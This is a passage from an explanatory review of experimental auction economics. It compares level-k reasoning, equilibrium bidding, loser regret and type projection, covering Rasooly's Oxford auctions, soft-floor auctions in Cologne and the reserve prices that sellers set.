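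Equilibrium bids are very different. Suppose both bidders follow a rule β(v) that rises with value, and ignore the gaps between whole numbers. A bidder with value v who bids as if their value were z beats every rival with a value below z, and so earns v × z/100 − β(z) on average. In equilibrium the best z must be v itself. This requires β′(v) = v/100, which gives

β(v) = v²/200.

The equilibrium bid is 2 at a value of 20, 12.5 at a value of 50 and 32 at a value of 80. In equilibrium, a bidder with value 80 expects a bid of 32 to win 80% of the time and earn 32 on average. A level-1 (L1) bidder with the same value would expect that bid to win only 32% of the time and lose 6.7 on average, because L1 expects the rival to bid far more than an equilibrium bidder does.

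### A first-price auction with cancelled bids

Rasooly's other design is a first-price auction in which each bid has a 50% chance of cancellation. A cancelled bid cannot win, and the bidder pays nothing.

Without cancellation, L1's mistaken belief only multiplies the chance of winning by a constant, which does not change the best bid. Cancellation also adds a constant. If L1's own bid stands, L1 thinks it wins with probability 1/2 + b/202, so

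expected profit = (v − b)(1/2 + b/202).

A bid of 0 wins half the time, and each extra unit adds only half a percentage point to the chance of winning. For every value up to 100, bidding above 0 lowers expected profit, so L1 bids 0. L2 bids 1 if their value is above 2, and L3 bids 2 if their value is above 4.

Equilibrium bidders also bid less than they would without cancellation. But they expect the rival's bids to lie between 0 and 25, so raising their own bid improves their chances by more than L1 thinks. The same steps as in the all-pay auction give

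β(v) = v²/(200 + 2v),

or 17.8 at a value of 80. Rasooly calculated that the gap between L1 and equilibrium bids is widest when a bid has a 54% chance of standing, and chose 50% because it is easier to understand.

### The Oxford experiment

Rasooly ran the experiment online in August 2021 with 84 Oxford students, who had to pass a quiz on the rules before each auction. They took part in each auction twice, against a different person each time, without learning anyone's bid in between. Each time, they entered bids for ten possible values, one of which would count, much as in the New York experiment on regret. The students had little chance to learn from experience, which should favor level-k.

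The table shows the average bids of the roughly two thirds of students who could bid any whole number. The predictions are averages over evenly spread values.

| | All-pay auction | First-price auction with cancelled bids |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | 0 | 0 |
| L2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| L3 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Equilibrium | 16.7 | 9.7 |
| Actual bids | 22.2 | 23.6 |

Equilibrium predicts bids that are too low in both auctions, but level-k predicts bids even lower, close to zero. Rasooly gave level-k an advantage by matching each bid to whichever of the first three levels came closest to it. Its average error was still 19.8 in the all-pay auction and 21.3 in the auction with cancelled bids, compared with 13.3 and 15.1 for equilibrium. Rasooly calls these root-mean-square errors, which give extra weight to large misses. They are probably mean absolute errors, the measure specified in the registered *Analysis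 plan*, because a later table gives larger figures, 18.2 and 21.7, for the same equilibrium predictions.

The other students could bid only multiples of 5 rather than any whole number. L2 and L3 bidders should then bid 5 and 10 instead of 1 and 2, about a fivefold increase, while the average equilibrium bid in the auction with cancelled bids rises by only 4.7%. In that auction, both groups bid 46% of the average value. In the all-pay auction, the share was 45% with whole numbers and 50% with multiples of 5, but the difference in average bids was not significant. This comparison is useful because it doesn't depend on how far each theory's predictions are from the actual level of bids.

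### Thirty-two steps of reasoning

Level-k could fit the bids better than equilibrium when Rasooly allowed every level, but only by assigning most people to very high levels, typically between 30 and 35. In the auction with cancelled bids, it placed most people at level 32, some at level 1, and nobody in between. The BIC almost never favoured adding such high levels.

It is hard to believe that anyone reasons 32 steps ahead, and the number probably has no psychological meaning. Each of the first levels bids 1 more than the level below, but this pattern eventually breaks down, and in the auction with cancelled bids the predictions repeat every 29 levels. The fitting procedure picks levels that happen to bid high enough, but no level in that auction bids more than 20, which is less than the average bid.

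Rasooly also estimated a model with an equilibrium type and the first three levels. With whole-number bids, 82% of the students in the all-pay auction and 76% in the auction with cancelled bids belonged to the equilibrium type. These shares overstate equilibrium's success. In the auction with cancelled bids, equilibrium bids never exceed 25, but the estimated noise around them has a standard deviation of 27.3. A student could therefore bid almost anything and still count as an equilibrium bidder, and it seems that most students who did not bid close to 0 were classified this way.

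### Levels in the 11–20 game

If a person's level reflects how deeply they reason, or how deeply they think others reason, people with high levels in one game should tend to have high levels in another. Rasooly tested this with a version of a game that Arad and Rubinstein designed to encourage level-k reasoning (*The 11–20 Money Request Game*, 2012).

In the original game, two players each ask for a whole number of shekels from 11 to 20 and receive what they ask for. A player who asks for exactly one less than the other gets 20 more. L0 asks for 20, the obvious choice for someone who ignores the other player. L1 asks for 19, L2 for 18 and L3 for 17. Of 108 students in Tel Aviv, 74% asked for 17, 18 or 19, whereas 45% would be expected to in equilibrium. Almost all of them explained their choice by describing this kind of step-by-step reasoning.

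The reasoning in this version eventually cycles, because the best reply to 11 is 20. Rasooly used a variant from Alaoui and Penta's *Endogenous Depth of Reasoning* (2014) that gives both players 10 extra if they choose the same number. The best reply to 11 is then 11, so the reasoning stops there.

Students' levels in this game had a correlation of 0.00 with their levels in the auction with cancelled bids and −0.09 with their levels in the all-pay auction. The 95% intervals are wide (−0.37 to 0.37 and −0.44 to 0.30), about as expected with fewer than 30 people, so a moderate positive correlation is still possible. Alaoui and Penta also found that the same people reason further when the stakes are higher or when they think their opponents are more sophisticated, so a person may not have one fixed level. Rasooly notes that Georganas, Healy and Weber (2015) found no correlation between levels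 in two families of games that were not auctions, so a lack of correlation may be a problem for level-k in general, not only in auctions.

The students' own explanations are more informative. About 55% mentioned that a higher bid wins more often but leaves less profit. Rasooly looked for cases where a student guessed how the rival would bid and tried to respond to that guess, and found only two. One student wrote that low bids made sense because the rival's bid might be cancelled, but that it was worth bidding a little more than 1 in case the rival had the same idea. This student's bids were close to those of the low levels. People cannot always describe how they made a decision, but the students in Tel Aviv easily described level-k reasoning when they used it.

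### Could a different version of level-k survive?

Risk aversion cannot help level-k in the all-pay auction, because L1 expects any positive bid to lose money on average and so bids 0 even if it is risk-averse. In the auction with cancelled bids, risk aversion raises both L1's bid and the equilibrium bid. Rasooly estimated risk aversion with a separate task and found an average r of 0.72, where r = 1 means risk-neutral. With this r and a value of 80, L1 bids about 4 instead of 0, and an equilibrium bidder bids 23 instead of 18. The root-mean-square error is then 26.9 for level-k and 19.4 for equilibrium. The estimate of r is fragile, because Rasooly left out two people with extreme choices, and including them would make the average student appear to like risk.

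The cognitive hierarchy model also predicts bids less accurately than equilibrium. In these auctions, the best response to a mixture of lower levels is close to L2's bid. With the average number of steps set at 1.9, the estimate from the 11–20 game, the model's error was 31.3 in the auction with cancelled bids, compared with 21.7 for equilibrium, and 23.8 in the all-pay auction, compared with 18.2. Equilibrium still predicted better when Rasooly used only the first round, included students who had made clearly irrational bids, or assumed that level-k bidders choose the highest of several equally good bids.

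The choice of L0 matters more. In the all-pay auction, L1 bids 0 against any L0 whose bids are at least as high as random ones. But suppose L0 bids at random between 0 and its own value, the only plausible alternative that Rasooly could think of. Low bids are then more common, and L1's best bid in the all-pay auction becomes

b = 100 × e^(−100/v).

With this L0, L1 bids about 29 at a value of 80 and 14 at a value of 50, close to the equilibrium bids of 32 and 12.5. In the auction with cancelled bids, L1 bids about 13 at a value of 80, compared with 17.8 in equilibrium. Changing L0 in this way therefore removes most of the difference the experiment was meant to test.

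Rasooly rejects this L0 because it predicts bids that are far too low in ordinary first-price auctions with uniform values, which is a good reason not to use it for every auction format. If researchers can choose a new L0 for each format after seeing the bids, the model no longer predicts anything. A defender could still argue that people start from different first thoughts in different auctions, and nobody has much experience of all-pay auctions. Rasooly calls the conclusion that no other L0 would work more speculative than the main result.

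### Is a prediction of zero a fair test?

When a theory predicts a bid of 0, mistakes can only push bids above the prediction. An L1 bidder would expect to lose very little from some of these mistakes. In the all-pay auction, an L1 bidder with a value of 100 expects to lose only 0.50 by bidding 50 instead of 0. If winning were worth 2 more to this bidder, the best bid would jump from 0 to 100. The prediction is therefore fragile at the highest values. It is much more robust at a value of 50, where an L1 bidder expects to lose about 11 by bidding 22. Students bid more than the equilibrium amount mainly at low and medium values, so small expected losses at the highest values cannot explain all of the overbidding.

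How the model treats mistakes may still have affected the result. In Crawford and Iriberri's version, bidders make mistakes more often when those mistakes cost them less. An L1 bidder in the all-pay auction would then bid more on average at higher values, as the students did, because overbidding seems to cost less there. Rasooly tried such errors and found that they favoured L1 over every higher level. Rasooly considered this a defect because L1's best bids were the furthest from the data, and switched to errors that are equally likely in both directions around the predicted bid, except at the limits of the range. This choice counts against a theory whose predictions lie at the bottom of the range. It would be fairer to level-k to compare the two theories with both level-k and equilibrium bidders making less costly mistakes more often.

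### Beating level-k does not make equilibrium right

The students' average bid in the auction with cancelled bids was more than twice the average that equilibrium predicts. Rasooly (2022), in *Three essays on auctions*, accepts that equilibrium may also be an unsuccessful theory of bidding, even if level-k is worse.

Mistaken beliefs alone cannot explain some of these bids. A bid of 0 wins whenever the rival's bid is cancelled, which happens half the time, so it earns at least half the bidder's value on average. A bid above half the value earns less than that even if it is certain to win. Someone who cares only about expected money should therefore never bid that high, whatever they believe about the rival. Many students must have bid that high, because otherwise the root-mean-square distance from the equilibrium bids could not have been much above 17, and it was 21.7. These students must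 have wanted something besides expected money, or failed to work out what cancellation implied.

The students may have overlooked the cancellation rule. Without it, the equilibrium bid would be half the bidder's value, and their bids averaged 46% of the average value. But they bid almost the same share in the all-pay auction, where the average equilibrium bid is a third of the average value. Many may have bid a little less than half their value whatever the rules.

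### Evidence from other auctions

Rasooly (2023) concludes that level-k "cannot explain behavior in auctions". That conclusion is too broad, because both auctions in the experiment had private values, and level-k's best results come from common-value auctions. The experiment does show that the model can fail badly in simple auctions with inexperienced bidders.

Rasooly suggests two reasons. Auctions may offer no obvious starting point for thinking about how others will bid, whereas the 11–20 game offers asking for 20. Bidders with private information also have to combine a guess about the rival's bidding rule with the distribution of the rival's values to work out their best bid.

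Gneezy's 2005 experiment removed the second difficulty by using common-value auctions with no private information. A step-level model then predicted bids better than equilibrium in the second-price auction, but not in the first-price auction. Making the calculation easier was therefore not enough for the model to beat equilibrium in both formats. As in Gneezy's first-price auction, winners in Rasooly's auctions paid their own bids.

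Several researchers have applied level-k to bids outside the laboratory, including Gillen (2009), An (2017), and Hortaçsu and colleagues (2019), who studied electricity markets. These studies assume limited reasoning more than they test it, and Rasooly points out that they do not set out to compare the model's accuracy with that of equilibrium. He adds that the comparison would be difficult when researchers do not know what the object was worth to each bidder. In the earlier example with two bidders and mostly low values, a bid of 0.30 could come from an equilibrium bidder with a value of 0.9 or a random L1 bidder with a value of 0.6. A researcher who sees only the bid needs further assumptions or data to tell them apart, so a level estimated from such a market depends partly on the model used to estimate it.

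## Can regret and level-k be separated, or combined in one bidder?

Loser regret changes what bidders want, and level-k reasoning changes what they expect their rivals to do. Both could therefore affect the same bidder, and whether an experiment can separate their effects depends on the auction.

### Where the predictions differ

The table compares two bidders. One feels loser regret but forecasts rivals' bids correctly, and the other is a random L1 bidder who feels no regret. "Above" and "below" are relative to the risk-neutral equilibrium.

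| Auction | Loser regret | Random L1 | What people do |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-price, private values, uniform | Above | Same as equilibrium | Usually bid above |
| First-price, private values, mostly low | Above | Above | Few experiments |
| First-price, private values, mostly high | Above | Below | Few experiments |
| Second-price, private values | Same as equilibrium | Same as equilibrium | Mostly bid above |
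| First-price, common value, three or more bidders | Somewhat above | Far above | Bid far above and often lose money |
| First-price, single auction, when losers will learn the winning bid | Higher than without feedback | No change | Bid higher in New York, no change in Prague |

Neither theory explains overbidding in second-price auctions with private values, and combining them doesn't help, because bidding one's value is still the best choice under both.

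Loser regret raises bids in common-value auctions, but probably not enough to explain winners' losses. The earlier first-price auction had six bidders and signals spread over a range of 24. If losers in that auction learn both the winning bid and the object's value, regret with α = 1 raises the equilibrium bid for a signal of x from x − 12 to about x − 9.8. The winner's expected profit falls from 3.4 to 1.2 but stays positive. Winners lose money on average only if α is above about 2.2. If everyone is a random L1 bidder, they bid x − 4 and the winner loses 4.6 on average, even without regret.

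Changing the feedback bidders expect after a single auction should separate the theories, because a level-k bidder has no reason to care about that feedback. But the test would be informative only if bids changed, since people may regret losing whether or not they see the winning bid.

### A level-k bidder with regret

The condition for the best bid with regret contains the bidder's belief about the chance of winning, G(b), and holds whether or not that belief is correct:

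(1 + α)(v − b)G′(b) = (1 + β)G(b).

To combine the theories, we only need to put a level-k belief into this condition. With uniform values, a random L1 bidder believes that G(b) = (b/V)^(N−1), so G′(b)/G(b) = (N−1)/b, and

b = (N−1)(1+α)v / ((N−1)(1+α) + 1 + β).

A bidder with the same regrets bids exactly this in equilibrium. A random L2 bidder who thinks rivals feel the same regret expects them to bid a fixed share of their values. That multiplies G(b) by a constant, which cancels, and the same happens at every higher level. Bids in these auctions can therefore show how strong a bidder's regret is, but not the bidder's level.

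Two of the Prague experiments fit this result. Without feedback, people bid 0.71 of their value against a computer that bid at random and 0.69 against another person. They knew how the computer would bid and had to guess how the person would, but this made little difference.

An experimenter could still separate the levels by asking people how likely they are to win. With four bidders, a value of 80, α = 1 and no winner regret, an L1 bidder and an equilibrium bidder both bid 68.6, but the L1 bidder expects to win 32% of the time and the equilibrium bidder 51%.

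### Changing the distribution of values

Bids alone can separate the theories if values are not uniform. Let two bidders have values between 0 and 1, with F(v) = v^a as before, and leave out winner regret. If the rival bids a fixed share of their value, G(b) is proportional to b^a, and the condition becomes (1 + α)(v − b) = b/a. The equilibrium bid with regret is therefore

b = a(1+α)v / (a(1+α) + 1).

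A random L1 bidder thinks that G(b) = b whatever the distribution of values, and bids

b = (1+α)v / (2+α).

| Bidder | Mostly low values (a = 1/2) | Uniform values (a = 1) | Mostly high values (a = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium, no regret | v/3 | v/2 | 2v/3 |
| Equilibrium, α = 1 | v/2 | 2v/3 | 4v/5 |
| Random L1, no regret | v/2 | v/2 | v/2 |
| Random L1, α = 1 | 2v/3 | 2v/3 | 2v/3 |

When low values are common, a regretful equilibrium bidder and an L1 bidder without regret both bid v/2, half their value v. A researcher who ran only this auction could not tell which theory explained the overbidding. When high values are common, the regretful bidder bids 4v/5 and the L1 bidder still bids v/2.

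In the last row, where values are mostly high, an L1 bidder with α = 1 bids 2v/3, the same as the risk-neutral equilibrium bid. Regret raises the bid and the mistaken belief lowers it by the same amount, so a bidder with both would look perfectly rational if we observed only this auction.

Running both auctions with the same people avoids this problem. Let s be the share of value that a person bids. In equilibrium, s/(1−s) equals a(1+α), so it is four times as large when a = 2 as when a = 1/2. For an L1 bidder, it equals 1 + α in both auctions. The proportional change in s/(1−s) between auctions therefore doesn't depend on α, the strength of regret. Researchers can infer what people believe from that change, and how much they regret losing from the level of their bids.

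This test can detect only random L1 bidders, because truthful L1 and L2 bidders with regret bid the same as regretful equilibrium bidders in all three columns, and random L2 bidders do so except at some high values. Subjects may also misunderstand unusual value distributions, as Rasooly feared. Someone who ignored the distribution and treated all values as equally likely would bid exactly like a random L1 bidder, even without thinking that their rival bids at random. And because risk aversion with r = 1/(1+α) gives the same bids as loser regret, the experimenter would still have to vary feedback, or something else that affects only regret, to find out why people wanted to bid high.

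### Could regret rescue level-k in Rasooly's auction?

Without regret, L1 bids 0 in the first-price auction where each bid has a 50% chance of cancellation. With loser regret, L1's condition becomes (1 + α)(v − b) = 100 + b, ignoring the gaps between whole numbers. This gives

b = ((1+α)v − 100) / (2+α),

or 0 if the result is negative. With α = 1 and a value of 80, L1 now bids 20, so regret removes the most embarrassing prediction of the level-k model.

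But regret also raises the equilibrium bid, which is still closer to the data than L1's bid. With α = 1, the average bid is 8.3 for L1 and 16.7 in equilibrium, while the Oxford students bid 23.6 on average. Matching their average requires an α of about 3.2 for L1 and 2.4 in equilibrium, both well above the 1.23 estimated from the New York experiment. Even with α = 3.2, L1 would bid nothing at values below 24.

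### An existing model with both

*Adversarial risk analysis for auctions using non-strategic play and level-k thinking* (Ejaz, Joshi and Joe, 2021) combines regret with level-k reasoning, but to advise a bidder rather than to explain experiments. In adversarial risk analysis, the bidder uses their own probability judgments about rivals' values, wealth and regrets, and doesn't assume that everyone knows the same distributions.

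The example bidder, Brenda, has $250 and values the item at $200. She expects Charles to be the wealthier of her two rivals and treats him as her only serious competitor. The model assumes that being richer than one's competitor strengthens loser regret and weakens winner regret. The table shows Brenda's average best bid for different regret weights, before the adjustment for wealth.

| Regret weights | Level 1 | Level 2 |
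|---|---|---|
| Winner 1, loser 1 | $114 | $123 |
| Winner 1, loser 4 | $147 | $158 |
| Winner 4, loser 1 | $80 | $88 |

Ejaz and colleagues say that Brenda bids more at level 2 because she now thinks of her rivals as strategic. But their level-2 example also changes her beliefs about Charles, putting his value between $50 and $300 instead of between $30 and $250. Suppose a level-2 Brenda kept the level-1 beliefs about his value and wealth and still expected him to bid about 66% of his value. With both weights at 1, she would bid about $112, slightly less than at level 1. The example therefore doesn't show that a higher level raises bids.

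Their definition of loser regret, the amount by which the winning bid exceeded the loser's own, is also unusual. Under this definition, someone who loses by a dollar feels almost no regret, however much profit they missed. In Prague, people expected to regret a narrow loss more than a wide one, which fits a measure based on missed profit, v − z, better.

### Measuring expectations and bids separately

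A more direct approach is to ask bidders what they expect and then check whether their bids are the best response to those expectations. Kirchkamp and Reiß (2011), in *Out-of-equilibrium bids in first-price auctions*, did this both when bidders were alike and when they differed. They concluded that bids departed from equilibrium because people did not choose the risk-neutral best response to their expectations, not because the expectations were wrong. An earlier version, *Expectations in first-price auctions* (2006), adds that if wrong expectations explained anything, it was underbidding.

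This is evidence against level-k as an explanation of overbidding. A 2008 version of the paper lists Crawford and Iriberri's model among the theories that explain overbidding by wrong expectations. The evidence does not specifically support regret, since risk aversion and simple mistakes would also make people depart from the risk-neutral best reply.

Rasooly points out that level-k and equilibrium predict the same bids in Kirchkamp and Reiß's first experiment. This matters less because Kirchkamp and Reiß also asked bidders what they expected of their rivals, and the two theories imply different expectations even when the bids coincide. A better reason for caution is that asking people about their rivals may make them think harder than they otherwise would. In Koch and Penczynski's team experiment, few people spontaneously mentioned what the other side might do.

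Another way to isolate the response is to remove the rivals. Crawford and Iriberri describe an experiment by Dorsey and Razzolini, who compared first-price auctions with lotteries that gave people the same incentives as bidding in equilibrium. People overbid in the lotteries too, but by less than in the auctions. Crawford and Iriberri suggest that limited reasoning causes part of the overbidding. Risk aversion would also raise bids in both tasks, but neither explanation alone accounts for the larger effect in the auctions.

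Some bidders may not fit either theory. In *Heterogeneous bids in auctions with rational and markdown bidders* (2008), Kirchkamp and Reiß found that equilibrium described a fraction of bidders well. A larger fraction seemed either to take a constant amount off their value or to optimise against a population of others. When values are spread evenly from zero, linear regret and level-k both predict that bidders take off a constant share of their value instead.

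### A mistaken belief that looks like regret

In auctions with uniformly distributed values, level-k beliefs can't be detected from bids, but some other mistaken beliefs still affect them. One is Breitmoser's type projection, in which bidders exaggerate the chance that rivals share their value and so bid higher. A researcher who used such an auction to measure regret could therefore be measuring projection instead.

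In this model, a bidder maximises

(1 − ρ) × (expected profit given the true distribution of values) + ρ × (expected profit if all rivals had the bidder's own value),

where ρ is the strength of projection. Suppose two bidders have values between 0 and 100 and everyone bids half their value. For someone with a value of 80 and ρ = 0.5, a bid of 40 seems worth 26. The true distribution gives an expected profit of 32, but against a rival with the same value the bid would tie and earn only 20 on average. A bid of 41 seems worth 35.5, because it would be certain to beat that rival. One more unit appears to bring a large gain, much as it would for someone who dreads a near miss.

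Everyone has this reason to bid slightly more than a rival with the same value, but if bids rose close to value, winning would earn almost nothing. A bidder would then prefer to bid low and hope for a rival with a lower value. No single bid is stable, so bidders randomise in equilibrium. Breitmoser proves that this randomising produces overbidding with a tail of lower bids for two bidders in a family of first-price auctions that includes common values.

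Evidence from seven earlier experiments supports much of this. People overbid, and did so more in common-value auctions than in comparable private-value ones, as projection predicts. The variation in each person's bids did not change systematically with experience, which Breitmoser takes as a sign of deliberate randomising, although persistent carelessness could produce the same pattern. Bids in private-value auctions had the predicted tail of low bids, but in common-value auctions the tail was on the high side, which none of the theories predicted.

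Breitmoser also argues that the bids refute level-k because they form a single cluster, with at most a small secondary group, instead of one for each level. This argument fails for private-value auctions with uniform values, where all levels make the same bid. It is stronger for common-value auctions, where random L1 should bid well above the other types, although noisy choices can make two clusters look like one.

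The next table shows how well four models predicted bids in experiments that Breitmoser had not used to fit them. Lower scores are better. All four allow noisy choices and let bidders misjudge how noisy their rivals' choices are.

| Model | Inexperienced bidders | Experienced bidders |
|---|---|---|
| Expected money only | 4,261 | 4,069 |
| Risk aversion | 4,203 | 3,799 |
| Cursedness | 4,449 | 4,200 |
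| Projection | 4,034 | 3,686 |

This comparison does not include a model with regret. Breitmoser treats the New York evidence for loser regret as evidence against risk aversion and in favour of projection, but linear loser regret and risk aversion lead to the same best bids when values are private. The bids can differ when values are common, because risk aversion leaves the equilibrium bid unchanged in Breitmoser's analysis, whereas loser regret raises it when losers learn what the object was worth. A model with regret might therefore have predicted better than the one with risk aversion.

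The case against level-k is also weaker than it looks. When Breitmoser added projection to several models of belief, their scores for inexperienced bidders ranged only from 4,014 to 4,091, with the cognitive hierarchy best and level-k worst. The number of steps bidders reason seems to matter much less once they project their own values.

*Projection of Private Values in Auctions* (*American Economic Review*) independently derives overbidding in first-price auctions from a similar mistake. Its result also holds whether values are independent or related, and whether or not bidders draw them from the same distribution. Random L1 overbids only for some distributions, so the auction with mostly high values could distinguish it from both projection and regret.

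Projection is harder to separate from regret, but the auctions against computers help. Projection cannot explain why people in Prague overbid against a computer, because the computer had no value onto which they could project their own. Kirchkamp and Reiß's results are weaker evidence against projection than against level-k, because a bidder who projects may know exactly how a rival with any given value would bid and be wrong only about which values rivals are likely to have.

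Experiments by Engelmann and Strobel, which Breitmoser cites, indicate that people stop projecting only when they receive accurate information about others in a form that takes almost no effort to use. Another test would therefore be to show bidders how often rivals have similar values. If overbidding comes from projection, this should reduce it, but a bidder who already forecasts rivals correctly and regrets losing would have no reason to change their bid. At Penn State, however, people overbid even though the screen showed the chance of winning with any bid they typed in.

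## What would each model advise a seller to do?

A seller who believes that bidders regret losing should choose a first-price auction over a second-price one, because regret raises bids only where winners pay their own bid. Announcing the winning bid should also raise bids, although it did not in the one-shot replications. A seller who believes in level-k reasoning has to know how values are distributed and how L0 bidders behave before choosing an auction design.

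Both kinds of advice start from the reserve price, a tool from standard theory that sets the lowest price the seller will accept. Suppose there are two bidders with values spread uniformly between 0 and 100, and the seller has no use for the object. Without a reserve, either format brings in 33.3 on average. A reserve of 50 raises this to 41.7, because a bidder with a high value then has to pay at least 50 even if the rival's value is low. But the object stays unsold a quarter of the time, and many sellers are unwilling to keep it. They lower the price or hold another auction, which weakens the threat not to sell below the reserve.

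### An opening price that bidders may refuse

Bergemann, Breuer and colleagues (2025), in *Soft-Floor Auctions*, study a milder kind of reserve called a soft floor, which is an opening price set by the seller. Bidders who accept it enter an ascending auction that starts at that price. If only one bidder accepts, that bidder buys at the opening price. If nobody accepts, bidders compete with lower sealed bids under first-price rules. The seller can also set an ordinary "hard" reserve below the soft floor.

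In standard theory, the soft floor doesn't change who wins or what the seller earns on average. Suppose the opening price is 40. In the equilibrium of a first-price auction, a bidder with value 80 would bid 40 and win when the rival's value is below 80. If this bidder accepts the opening price instead, they also pay 40 and win in the same cases, so they are indifferent. Bidders with higher values accept, and bidders with lower values bid half their value. The bidder with the highest value still wins, and the seller still earns 33.3 on average. *Soft Floors in Auctions* (Zeithammer, 2019) shows that the same holds whenever all bidders draw their values from the same distribution.

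Loser regret breaks the tie. If the bidder with value 80 refuses and the rival accepts alone, the object sells for 40, and our bidder has missed a profit of 40. Accepting removes this danger, as in any English auction. Let s be the opening price, b(w) the first-price bid and w the value at which a bidder is indifferent. With two bidders and uniform values,

w(w − s) = w(w − b(w)) − α(100 − w)(w − s).

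The left side is the expected profit from accepting, and the right side is the expected profit from bidding b(w) minus the expected regret from the rival accepting alone (both multiplied by 100). With α = 1 and an opening price of 50, w is 63.4. A bidder with this value who accepts pays 50 instead of 42.3 when the rival's value is lower, but avoids a 37% chance of seeing the object sell for 13.4 less than it is worth to them. Without regret, nobody would accept an opening price of 50.

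Bergemann and colleagues prove that, with loser regret, some soft floor always earns more than a first-price auction with the same hard reserve. The soft floor also lets the seller lower the hard reserve, so the object sells more often. But the predicted gain is small. With α = 1, the best soft floor is about 56 and raises revenue from 44.4 to 45.1.

### Soft floors in the laboratory

The experiment took place in Cologne in April 2023. Its 244 students bid against each other in pairs for 48 rounds, with a new opponent each round and values drawn uniformly from 0 to 100. After every round, they learned the price and their own earnings. Some bid in first-price auctions and others in soft-floor auctions, with or without a hard reserve. To save time, the experimenters used a sealed second-price auction in place of the ascending one.

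The students' low bids implied an average weight of 0.41 on regret and 0.59 on profit, which makes α about 0.69. The table compares three calculated predictions with the revenue when there is no hard reserve. In all three predictions, bidders who refuse the opening price bid 63% of their value, as they would with either α = 0.69 or risk aversion of r = 0.59.

| Opening price | Actual revenue | Loser regret | Risk aversion | Accepting whenever value exceeds the opening price |
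|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (first-price auction) | 41.4 | 41.9 | 41.9 | 41.9 |
| 40 | 40.3 | 41.6 | 39.3 | 43.5 |
| 46 | 44.0 | 42.4 | 40.4 | 45.6 |
| 52 | 47.1 | 42.6 | 41.2 | 47.5 |
| 58 | 48.4 | 42.2 | 41.8 | 49.1 |

The two highest opening prices raised revenue significantly, by 14% and 17%. Efficiency, the value the winners got as a share of the maximum possible, stayed at about 97%.

Regret of the estimated strength explains little of this increase. It predicts a gain of less than 1 at an opening price of 52, where the actual gain was 5.6. The crude rule in the last column comes much closer at the two highest prices, and students whose value was above the opening price did accept it 88% of the time. Overall, 46% of bids accepted the opening price, whereas the calculated cutoffs imply about 31% and Bergemann and colleagues report that their model predicts 22%. In an earlier pilot,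 an opening price of 66 also raised revenue, from 40.1 to 46.0, although nobody with α = 0.69 should accept a price above 63.

Among first-price auctions with hard reserves, the most profitable had a reserve of 44 and earned 45.3 with an efficiency of 82%. A soft floor of 68 with a hard reserve of 32 earned significantly more (49.1) and was significantly more efficient (89%). The combination closest to the regret model's optimum, a soft floor of 62 with a hard reserve of 38, earned 46.4, which was not significantly more than the first-price auctions earned. A soft floor of 58 with no hard reserve earned nearly as much as the best combination and almost never left the object unsold.

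### Does the soft floor separate regret from risk aversion?

The regretful and risk-averse bidders in the table make the same first-price bids, but in principle they respond differently to an opening price. A risk-averse bidder at the cutoff has the same chance of winning whether they accept or decline, so only the price matters. They accept an opening price of 52 only if they would otherwise have bid at least 52, which requires a value of at least 83. The regretful bidder accepts at any value from 74 up. Bergemann and colleagues prove that a soft-floor auction is less profitable than a first-price auction when bidders are risk-averse. Since revenue rose with the soft floor, they rule out risk aversion as the explanation for overbidding.

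That conclusion is too strong. Most of the increase came from people who accepted more readily than either theory predicts. Bergemann and colleagues suggest that bidders may fear missing out, anchor on the opening price, or prefer an auction that needs less calculation, but say their experiment cannot separate these causes. Risk-averse people who dislike calculating could have behaved the same way.

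Students with a higher estimated regret weight tended to accept at lower values. The correlations between the weight and the cutoff were −0.29, −0.33 and −0.16 at the three lower opening prices, and the first two were significant. But the weights were estimated from how high people bid under first-price rules, and more risk-averse people would also bid higher and accept sooner.

Level-k reasoning can also produce early acceptance. A random L1 bidder expects to earn (v² − s²)/200 by accepting and v²/400 by refusing and bidding half their value, so they accept whenever v is above 1.41s. For an opening price of 52, this cutoff is 73.5, almost the same as the regretful bidder's. Two such bidders would raise the seller's revenue from 33.3 to 39.3, which is proportionally close to the increase in Cologne, though both amounts are too low. Two random L2 bidders would never accept 52, and revenue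 would fall to 30.1.

Outside the laboratory, online advertising exchanges adopted soft floors and later abandoned them. UCLA Anderson Review's *Why the Online Ad World Abandoned Soft-Floor Auctions* attributes this to the floors' complexity and failure to raise revenue. Software does the bidding on these exchanges, so regret and a dislike of calculation should have little effect on individual bids.

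### Sellers who fear their own regret

Sellers may also anticipate regret. Davis, Katok and Kwasnica (2011), in *Do Auctioneers Pick Optimal Reserve Prices?*, had 120 Penn State students each set reserve prices in 60 auctions. The auctions were second-price, and the bidders were computers that bid their values. The best reserve was 42 for sellers who faced mostly low values and 63 for those who faced mostly high values, regardless of the number of bidders.

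The best reserve price doesn't depend on the number of bidders because a small increase in the reserve matters only when all bidders but one have values below it. The seller gains a little if the remaining bidder's value is well above the reserve, and loses the sale if it is just at the reserve. Adding bidders makes both cases less likely by the same proportion.

The students nevertheless raised their reserves when they faced more bidders. With mostly low values, the average reserve rose from 19 with one bidder to 48 with ten, and with mostly high values it rose from 53 to 74. Sellers who could look up the chance of a sale and the average revenue for any reserve made the same mistake. The mistake loses the most revenue with a single bidder, who pays exactly the reserve. With one bidder and mostly low values, a reserve of 19 earns 8.1 on average, compared with 10.5 at the best reserve.

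Davis and colleagues explain the pattern with two kinds of regret. Sellers regret asking too much if the object doesn't sell and not asking for more if it does. With mostly low values and a reserve of 42, the object stays unsold 75% of the time with one bidder but only 6% with ten. Regret about asking too much therefore matters less as bidders are added, so the seller sets a higher reserve. Risk aversion, by contrast, lowers the reserve by the same amount for any number of bidders.

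The regret model fitted the reserves better than risk aversion or a model in which sellers misjudge probabilities. It was the best model for 40% of sellers without the extra information and 48% of those with it. But Davis and colleagues chose its form to match the pattern in the data, and other forms of regret can make the reserve fall as bidders are added. They also did not vary what sellers would learn afterwards. Even when they used the best-fitting model for each seller, more than half of the effect of adding bidders remained unexplained.

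Sellers reliably set higher reserve prices when there are more bidders. Long and Tong (2023), in *Replication Report for "Do Auctioneers Pick Optimal Reserve Prices?"*, repeated one condition with 81 students at Wisconsin and Michigan. Reserves rose by 3.2 and 2.8 per additional bidder, compared with 3.3 in the original data.

The cause of this mistake is less certain. *How Auctioneers Set Ex-Ante and Ex-Post Reserve Prices in English Auctions* (Shachat and Tan, 2019) studied buyers who set a maximum price before an auction among suppliers, or made the winning supplier a final offer after it. Regret and misjudged conditional probabilities explained the maximum prices about equally well. But for the final offers, the fitted regret model implied that buyers enjoyed missing a profitable purchase, while misjudged probabilities still explained the offers. Whatever the cause, a seller can avoid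 the mistake by fixing the reserve before finding out how many bidders there are.

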